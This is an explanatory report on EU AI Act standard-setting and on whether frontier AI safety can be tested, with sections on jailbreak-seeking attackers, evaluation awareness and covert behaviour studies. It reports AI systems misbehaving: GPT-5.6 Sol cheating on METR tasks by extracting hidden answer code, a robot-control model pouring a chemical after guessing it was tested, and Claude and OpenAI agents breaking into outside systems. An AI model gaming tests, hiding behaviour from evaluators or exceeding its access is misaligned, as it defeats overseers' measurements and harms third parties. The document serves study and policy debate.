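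### What the Commission asked JTC 21 to write

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. In May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the AI Act, the Commission asked JTC 21 to deliver standards on ten subjects by 30 April 2025, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. In 2025, the Commission replaced the request with a version that matched the adopted Act.

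The Commission doesn't write these standards, but it has more influence over them than a US agency has over an ANSI committee. Its officials attend the meetings as observers, and it can refuse to cite a finished standard in the Official Journal. Following an uncited standard gives no presumption of compliance. In a reply to the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission (2026) says a dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025. The main problems they found included the level of detail in the technical requirements and the structure and scope of the standards.

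The Commission's checklist for these reviews favours criteria that an inspector can verify. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. But Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies usually focus on processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

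Outsiders can compare drafts of the code but not JTC 21's drafts, because CEN and CENELEC don't release working documents. The public first sees a draft at the public enquiry, late in the process, and by then the committee may have added or dropped demanding clauses. The best-documented dispute is about which text to start from.

### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

The Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. That would have saved work for companies that already followed the standard. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

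Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organisation runs itself, while the Act regulates products. In the Act, "risk" means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO uses the word for risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh a harm to people's rights against its own profits. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose, and JTC 21 went through the text line by line to write its own standard, EN 18286.

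The companies lost this dispute because the Act set a requirement that their preferred standard, ISO/IEC 42001, didn't meet, and the Commission was willing to say so. A committee that didn't have to satisfy a law might well have adopted the standard, since, according to the same expert, nobody in the international committee had challenged its definition of risk. But the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and EN 18286 still consists largely of process criteria, as its subject requires.

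### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or were described by others as taking part. It added a few names from conference programmes and similar sources. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Almost a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Another four worked for Huawei.

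The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and the investigators correctly classified everyone they found, companies and consultancies could have had between 39 and 68 percent of the members, depending on who the missing 57 were. Consultants may well be overrepresented in the count, because they use LinkedIn to find clients and have more reason than most people to advertise their expertise. The investigators, however, saw no reason to assume a bias in who mentions the committee online.

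The Commission, however, cites a March 2025 survey of members by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Only people with access to the committee's online platform can read the results. Two months before the survey, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

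The membership may have changed in between, but how the two sources classified consultants could explain much of the gap. Without consultants, companies make up only 38 percent of the investigation's list. If the questionnaire counted self-employed consultants as independents, both sets of figures could be roughly right. The important fact is who pays the consultants, which they don't have to disclose.

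The national committees may be more important, because national bodies vote on European standards. Some publish lists of their members, which are firmer evidence than LinkedIn profiles. Industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society held 4 percent of the places in France and two of 89 in Britain. A multinational can also join the committee in every country where it has an office. One expert recalled hearing much the same opinion from people from seven countries, then realising they all had the same line manager.

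Industry's seats on a committee still don't prove that it got its way, as the comments on ISO 26000 showed. Groups with few members on a committee can have important roles. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European trade union confederation, ETUC, leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays these two organisations, and one each for consumers and the environment, to take part in standards work, but none of the four has a vote. ETUC receives about €366,000 a year for all subjects, not only AI.

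### How the standards bodies replied

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to get members' affiliations, consultants' clients and the committee's minutes published. In a statement attached to the Commission's answer, CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate on them, and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They also said they had done far more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, and mentioned a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They gave no figures on who the members work for.

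The Commission defended industry's role by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies will be the standards' main users. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude every AI company from JTC 21. That is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but it doesn't rule out requiring members to disclose them. ANSI's developers have to disclose members' affiliations on request and still find plenty of companies willing to take part.

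In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter dated 30 April, the European Ombudsman welcomed the Commission's detailed answers but found that important questions about transparency remained, including whether the Commission has any legal means of making the standards bodies more open. The inquiry was still open in October 2026.

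### Late standards and a shortened procedure

JTC 21 missed its April 2025 deadline for all the main standards. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the limited resources of the standards bodies, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing standard covered. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were stalling to keep the work at the international level. They offered no direct evidence, and Smith's reasons seem enough to explain a good part of the delay. The deadline was also very hard to meet because the committee had only two years to write the standards, and legislators were still changing the law during the first.

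In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. Normally a draft goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry result is positive and the vote is skipped, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. A standard could therefore be published with a serious gap that a consumer group had pointed out during the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary.

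They also set up a smaller drafting group to finish the most delayed texts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that a new calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments. Together, these changes gave more influence to the people writing the drafts.

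EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the main standards to come out. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, records a vote on formal approval that closed on 11 June 2026, so the committee seems not to have used the shortcut for it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates the adoption to 12 July. The catalogue entry marked the standard as "Not Harmonized", meaning the Official Journal hadn't yet cited it.

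A fact sheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. The risk management standard (prEN 18228) and the first part of a trustworthiness framework (prEN 18229-1) were still drafts.

### The 2026 Omnibus

Without these standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply with the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU digital laws. The new start date would depend on when standards and other guidance became available, with a final deadline in case they never did.

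Legislators chose fixed dates instead. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and is 16 months later than originally planned. The later date applies to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery, and is a year later than planned. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the obligations for the listed uses would have started. It didn't postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers, which had applied since August 2025.

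The Omnibus kept the substance of the high-risk requirements largely unchanged but delayed them by more than a year. The delay was a larger concession than most of the edits to the code, and it was made by legislators rather than a drafting committee. Industry had lobbied for a delay and had a good argument for one, because the standards weren't ready. It is much less clear whether companies had helped to make the standards late, apart from the year lost over ISO/IEC 42001.

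The postponement also changed the companies' incentives. Before it, a late standard hurt them, because the law would bind them without an easy way to show compliance. If they now expect legislators to postpone the rules whenever standards are late, they have a reason to delay the standards. Fixed dates weaken that incentive compared with the Commission's proposal, under which each month of delay in the standards could have postponed the rules further.

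The Commission has another way to discourage delay, because the Act lets it write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. Anyone who followed these would also be presumed to comply. In February 2026 the Commission said it wasn't planning to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

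## Can safety results be specified and measured for frontier AI?

The chairs of the EU's code of practice asked readers where to set limits on dangerous capabilities, then left each company to set its own. A committee writing a consensus standard for frontier AI would face the same problem. It could write a performance criterion today, but a pass would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a hard hat, because attackers look for whatever the test missed and some models can detect when they are being tested.

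### One aim written in three ways

The table shows one example aim, preventing a model from giving serious help with a cyberattack, written as each type of criterion. The wording and figures are invented.

| | Design criterion | Performance criterion | Process criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "Filters shall scan every request and every answer, and block any that contain working attack code." | "An independent team shall make 3,000 attempts to get help with steps of a practice attack that it cannot complete alone. None shall succeed." | "Before each release, the developer shall assess the risk of serious help, compare it with a written limit of its own, and record who approved the release." |
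| What an auditor checks | Whether the filters run on every route to the model, including business customers' access | How the team chose its attempts and judged success, whether it reported all of them, and whether it tested the version on sale | Whether the assessment exists, predates the release and has a signature |
| How a dangerous model could pass | The filters miss attack code in an unusual form | Attackers use a method the team never tried | The developer set a lax limit |

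The design criterion is the quickest to check, but it would tie developers to filters even after someone found a better method. Safety methods change quickly. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers had mostly used human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests. Newer research suggested that intervening in how a model internally represents harmful behaviour may work better.

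The performance criterion leaves the method open, but the committee has to decide what counts as serious help. An attacker and an engineer defending a network may ask for the same code. If the test counts only harmful answers, a model that refuses every question about security will pass. The first child-resistant bottles passed a test with a similar gap, because it didn't check whether adults could open them. The committee would need a second test that limits how many legitimate requests a model may refuse.

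### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the independent team makes n attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

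The 3 is minus the natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded. After 300 attempts without a failure, the bound is about 1 percent. A model that fails more often than that would get through all 300 without a failure less than one time in 20. The 3,000 attempts in the table support a bound of 0.1 percent, and a bound of 0.01 percent needs about 30,000. If each attempt takes an expert an hour, 30,000 attempts would take 15 people a year.

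Even that bound allows a lot of harm from a popular model. If people make a million harmful requests, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 lets 100 of them through.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good models. With 300 attempts, a model that fails 0.1 percent of the time still has a 26 percent chance of failing the test. The committee could instead allow one failure in 475 attempts. This supports the same 1 percent bound, but the same model would pass 92 percent of the time. Someone comparing drafts might see the change from no failures to one as a concession to industry, although it doesn't weaken the standard.

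Testing alone can't show that a system meets the limits some other industries use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. By the 3/n rule, a test would need three billion flight-hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

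Aviation avoids this problem by relying on engineering as well as tests. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. This approach is harder for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has certain properties, to be difficult to apply to such complex systems.

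### Attackers don't choose at random

The formula assumes that the test attempts resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. Attackers deliberately break this assumption. Once someone finds a phrasing that gets past the safeguards, they can reuse and share it. The failure rate for everyone who uses that phrasing may be close to 100 percent, even if the average over all phrasings is 1 in 10,000.

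A gap in the test can do as much damage even if the attacker isn't clever. Suppose the team's attempts cover 95 percent of the ways people ask for help, and the model never fails on those. On the other 5 percent, perhaps requests in a language that nobody on the team speaks, it fails half the time. The true failure rate is 2.5 percent, yet the team could make 30,000 attempts without seeing a failure and report an upper bound of 1 in 10,000.

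Attempts can also depend on one another. If the team writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the 300 attempts contain only as much information as 30, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. The bound also applies only to the version of the model the team tested, so strictly speaking the count starts again whenever the developer retrains the model or changes its filters.

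A committee could account for adaptive attackers by having testers learn from each attempt and continue until they get past the safeguards or use up a fixed budget. The result would be the effort needed to break the safeguards, such as 200 expert hours, instead of a failure rate. That is closer to what a defender wants to know, but it depends on the testers' skill, so two laboratories could get different results for the same model. The European Commission's checklist for harmonised standards includes reproducibility of tests, which this method might not achieve.

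### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that detects a test could cheat on it, as Volkswagen's software did on emissions tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

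These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, since a model that hid its ability would score too low.

There is some evidence that a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation. Because the experimenters changed the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

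*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, gives more mixed evidence. In hazardous tasks where researchers could read the reasoning, models seemed to suspect a test in 19 percent of single-turn episodes, but in only 6 percent of episodes where they controlled the robot in a continuing loop. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39 percent of the others. If the suspicion caused this difference, and the model suspected a test in half of the test episodes, testers would measure an unsafe rate of about 32 percent when the rate in real use was 39 percent.

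But the suspicion may not have caused it. For instance, the most artificial-looking tasks may also have been the most obviously dangerous. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably being tested, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a chemical, and poured it. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look worse as well as better.

Running more trials doesn't help with this problem. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, 30,000 clean attempts give a precise bound on how it behaves in tests, but not outside them. Li and colleagues recommend reporting awareness scores next to safety results. A standard could require this, but the committee would have to define the score carefully. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind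 of awareness they measure.

### Three estimates for one model

Cheating on a test can also make a model's capabilities hard to measure. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

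In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
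|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Suppose a standard required stronger safeguards for models with a time horizon above 48 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the limit by the first method and above it by the other two. A committee could settle on METR's usual method, but that method gives a model no credit for a task it cheated on but could have solved honestly. The estimate may then be too low, which is more dangerous in a safety standard than an estimate that is too high.

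METR still judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement seems reasonable, but it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

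METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A standard that passes models with few recorded failures could therefore pass models that hide their failures well, along with those that are safe.

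### Tests that wear out

Even a good test may not stay useful for long. METR's coding tasks take people a day at most, so METR would need longer tasks to measure a model that can do work lasting weeks.

A test of hacking ability could stop being useful in the same way. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the test can't show which of them is more dangerous, and all of them would meet a threshold such as "more than half the tasks solved".

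A formal standard could keep an outdated test for years. American National Standards normally come up for review within five years, and the EU's first main AI standard was adopted more than three years after the Commission requested it. Schuett and colleagues warn that detailed testing requirements may quickly become obsolete, and that voluntary standards can be slow to update when the process requires consensus among many parties.

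To move faster, a committee could keep the aim in the standard and let a smaller technical group replace the tests every few months. But that group would make some of the committee's most important decisions, perhaps without the committee's balance of interests or its duty to answer objections.

### Capability and risk thresholds

Because direct limits on harm are so hard to test, most developers use capability thresholds. A capability threshold names something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as attacking a company's network without human help, and requires extra safeguards once a model can do it. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, it might state that the chance of criminals using the model to cause a billion dollars of damage in a year must not rise by more than 0.1 percentage points. (The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ computing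 operations is easier to measure than either, but Koessler and colleagues would use such compute thresholds only as a first filter.)

Risk thresholds address what people care about. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable. British nuclear regulation, for example, treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

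The risk is hard to estimate. Suppose 200 criminal groups try to use a model each year, a tenth of them get past its safeguards, and the model's help raises each successful group's chance of causing a billion dollars of damage by 1 in 10,000. The added risk is about 0.2 percentage points, twice the limit. But if each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.007 to 5.4 percentage points. A company that wanted to release the model could choose defensible inputs that put the estimate under the limit. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive to produce low estimates among their arguments against risk thresholds.

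They suggest combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and uses those capabilities as the practical limits. This gives a reason for each capability threshold, where otherwise a company might pick one that its next model won't reach. But the limits still depend on an uncertain estimate of risk, made at an earlier stage where outsiders may find it harder to see. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

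Someone also has to weigh a model's harms against its benefits, because a model that helps attackers may help defenders more. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers here. A standards committee could propose a figure, but its members would be deciding how much risk everyone else must bear.

Capability thresholds avoid some of these problems because evaluators can test a capability directly. Evaluators still have to elicit the model's best performance, and a model that recognises the test might deliberately underperform. A capability is also only a rough guide to harm. Two models with equal hacking skill pose different risks if one is available to anybody and the other only to a few vetted security firms.

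### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries adopted them later. For the cyberattack aim, a developer might argue that its model lacks the necessary skill, or that the safeguards would stop anyone from using that skill. It would have to support each step with test results, monitoring records or other evidence. An examiner could ask why the developer believes the tests resemble real attacks, which the 3/n formula assumes.

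Feakins and colleagues support the method but think AI researchers have borrowed too little of it. In their view, most of the work on frontier AI uses a safety case to argue that a finished model is safe to release because the developer's tests found nothing wrong. Safety engineers start building the case during design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use. A case written just before release can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt objects that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning, and would rather they concentrate on collecting evidence. He has a point, since a company that has to argue its product is safe has little reason to look for evidence that it isn't.

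Safety cases also don't remove the need for standards. Carmakers can derive requirements for their systems from ISO 26262, which defines levels of safety integrity. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI has no established equivalent. Without one, each developer chooses which hazards to include and how much remaining risk to accept. However, they object to turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, because an argument has to fit the particular system and change with it.

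A committee could therefore require a safety case and list the hazards it must cover. This would help only if a competent examiner could reject a bad case. Otherwise, the requirement would be only a process criterion, which a developer could satisfy by writing the document.

Ordinary process criteria last longer than tests. A requirement to "assess the risk before release" will still make sense after today's benchmarks have become useless, and a committee can agree on it without agreeing on a number. But meeting these criteria doesn't guarantee a safe model, just as the meat plants' hazard plans didn't guarantee safe meat.

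### Principles or specific rules

Schuett and colleagues offer a way to decide how specific each requirement should be. A rule, such as "do not drive faster than 70 miles an hour", prescribes or forbids a particular behaviour. A principle, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves people to work out how to comply. Most requirements fall in between. Schuett and colleagues favour specific rules when people understand the risk, know which behaviour would reduce it, and need legal certainty. They also ask whether companies' incentives match the public interest. They think the details should be filled in by whoever has the expertise and the right incentives and can update the text quickly enough.

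They applied these questions to nine safety practices. Requirements to report information could already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. Security requirements could be moderately specific. Requirements on testing for dangerous capabilities and preventing misuse should stay abstract for now, even in voluntary standards, because methods are changing and developers know best how to get the most out of their own models. They argue that standards bodies shouldn't tell developers which practices to use against misuse, but could set objectives, such as a certain level of robustness to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards.

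That objective is a performance criterion, which is hard to reconcile with their advice on testing. "A certain level of robustness" means little until someone specifies the attacks, the scoring and the limit. If the standard leaves testing methods to developers, as they recommend, developers will largely decide how strict the objective is.

Schuett and colleagues consider AI companies' incentives misaligned with the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies apply the principles. They expect the approach to become more rule-based as best practices emerge. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles. The paper explains that nuclear technology came from the military, so regulators at first knew more than the industry did, which is not true of AI.

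The main objection to principles is that this oversight may not exist. The recommendation assumes that regulators can judge a company's safety practices even if they couldn't have written detailed rules. New Zealand's building certifiers couldn't judge the walls they approved, and NIST's AI centre has a small budget and no permanent leader. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues expected regulators to gain some of the necessary expertise soon. They accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

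Rules have problems too, because they can be out of date by the time a committee agrees on them and companies may look for loopholes. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen as an example of gaming the rules, while Coglianese uses the same case to warn about performance standards. The case fits both descriptions because a numerical limit with a fixed test is a specific rule that sets a required result.

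The answers to their questions can also differ between parts of one criterion. In the cyberattack example, a committee could already write firm rules on who does the testing, which version they test, how they score cheating, and whether they must report every attempt. None of these rules depends on knowing how much risk is acceptable. The committee could leave the limit open until measurements improve, and require each developer to publish the limit it used.

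## Would frontier AI safety standards follow the same course, and what could alter it?

LEO-4000 began as a demanding draft. Its committee later agreed to measure results, and the finished standard had an easy entry level and few known users. A committee on frontier AI would face many of the same pressures, but it would deal with a few very large companies instead of thousands of farms, and some of those companies have asked Congress to regulate them.

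### Why the course might be the same

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else on a committee would. *Taking Standards Seriously*, by the law researchers Mueller and Yoo (2025), notes that private employers pay some new AI PhDs up to $800,000, which few public bodies could match. Mueller and Yoo see this as a reason to involve companies in writing standards, but concede that companies could use their knowledge to steer a standard in ways that less technical members wouldn't detect. Unilever had a similar advantage when it helped write the tea standard. A consumer delegate can argue for a limit of one safeguard failure in 1,000 attempts, but the developer may be the only one who knows whether its current model fails ten times as often.

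Firms leaving the standard is also a bigger threat when there are few of them. If six developers posed equal risks and one left, the standard would lose a sixth of its coverage. The other five would face a competitor without the costs of compliance, and Anthropic gave that kind of competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.

Mueller and Yoo view exit more favourably. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee and other web pioneers, frustrated with the slow pace of the Internet Engineering Task Force, founded the World Wide Web Consortium, which successfully standardised the web. But users of a bad web protocol soon notice that it doesn't work, whereas the people a weak AI safety standard fails to protect may not be the developer's customers.

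Safety may also be as hard an aim to agree on as sustainability was, because some people worry mostly about biological weapons, some about losing control of AI agents, and others about discrimination. Some don't want anyone to build the most powerful systems. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for ideas as different as mandatory kill switches and bans on superintelligence. The dispute over genetically modified crops showed that a committee can't settle whether a technology should exist by choosing how to measure it.

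Technology-neutral wording would let such a committee publish something anyway, because no developer would have to give up its methods. However, Mueller and Yoo doubt that simple performance measures suit AI's risks. If members can't agree on a number either, they will probably fall back on requiring a risk assessment and a written policy. AI standards will therefore most likely drift further than LEO-4000 did, towards process criteria. Most existing documents on frontier AI already consist of such criteria.

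### Why it might not be, or might matter less

The small number of firms also has advantages. A regulator could examine every frontier developer each year, whereas nobody could have inspected every American farm. A company that refuses to take part is easy to identify, and refusing achieves little if a law applies anyway. Most large American developers seem to have concluded this about the EU code.

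Developers also share a reputation, so each has a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would damage the whole industry and not just the company responsible.

The risk of a disaster that would hurt every developer doesn't necessarily give any of them a reason to act alone. Suppose a disaster would cost five developers $60 billion each, and each could spend $10 billion to cut the chance of it by ten percentage points. A developer that acts alone saves itself an expected $6 billion, so it loses $4 billion, although the group gains. If all five act, the chance falls by 50 points and each saves an expected $30 billion for its $10 billion. Developers in this position would have good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone, even though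 they might reasonably choose not to follow a voluntary one.

Such rules may be coming. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious federal bills that were on the table by early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors presented the outline as bipartisan (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

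None of these bills is close to certain to become law. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where they have a majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that President Trump, whose administration has opposed binding safety mandates, can veto whatever passes. Even a law that requires audits could leave the difficult part to a standards committee, and the companies would then fight harder over the standard's text.

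### How specific were the developers' requests?

In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, still thought AI companies needed "light regs", according to Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026). OpenAI did support state laws on frontier AI that emphasised transparency and public reporting.

OpenAI's technology then broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, while operating without human supervision. Anthropic disclosed in July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it reported a fourth case on 9 September. That same day, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

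OpenAI's request for mandatory federal safety rules covered testing standards, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, also lists evaluation gates before deployment. The gates are the most demanding item, since a model could fail one and stay unreleased, but OpenAI didn't define failure. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that OpenAI named no federal bill and left open both the capability thresholds and the assessors' powers.

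OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously lobbied against. Governor Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day of the announcement, so the support came too late to make much difference to those two. SB 813 doesn't itself require developers to commission audits, and AB 1405 gives the state until 2029 to set up its register of auditors.

Anthropic went further and wrote a bill, a private draft that Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework would cover only companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each company and have 72 hours to report an imminent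 risk.

The draft sets a high bar for blocking a model. The department would have to convince a federal judge that the model could foreseeably cause, in the near term, over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. The power could still be useful because the test concerns future risk, but the government might struggle to prove such a risk in court before any harm had occurred. Unlike the three bills in Congress, the draft would also override some state laws.

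The companies' requests include specific duties, and Anthropic's include numbers. As far as the public descriptions show, they don't include a limit on how often safeguards may fail or how much help a model may give an attacker. The companies may not know what limit to propose, since nobody else does either. But agreeing to tests is a much smaller concession than agreeing to a pass mark, so a committee shouldn't assume that developers who offered the first will accept the second.

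NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House suspect another motive. They say the companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. This charge doesn't fit OpenAI's text very well, because OpenAI asks Congress to regulate only the few companies with the most powerful models and to leave open models alone. A final law might not keep those limits.

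### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Mueller and Yoo want open, multistakeholder standards bodies to lead. They call this a "second-best" solution and argue that it is unfair to compare it with an ideal regulator that doesn't exist. They say that rival standards can compete, while a mistaken government rule binds everyone until somebody changes it, and that private standards apply across borders more easily. They accept that industry may capture a standards committee, but point out that it captures agencies too. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did.

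Mueller and Yoo's answer to the danger of a race to the bottom is less convincing. They expect that if companies moved to a lenient body while campaigners and academics wrote a stricter standard elsewhere, the public would turn against anyone who chose the lenient one. But the American product regulator estimated that the weaker of the two generator standards covered about six times as many generators as the stricter one. Mueller and Yoo also rely on the threat of regulation, which worked for generators up to a point. That threat has to be credible, so their case for private standards depends on a government that is able and willing to replace those standards.

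A coalition of campaign groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, opposes letting companies make these decisions. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the groups asked for standards that the government sets and enforces, and wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI, 2026). Their objection is to companies writing their own rules, so it doesn't directly address Mueller and Yoo's proposal for a mixed committee. But a mixed committee isn't accountable to voters either, and Mueller and Yoo accept that technical standards contain value judgements, such as how much risk of discrimination to tolerate.

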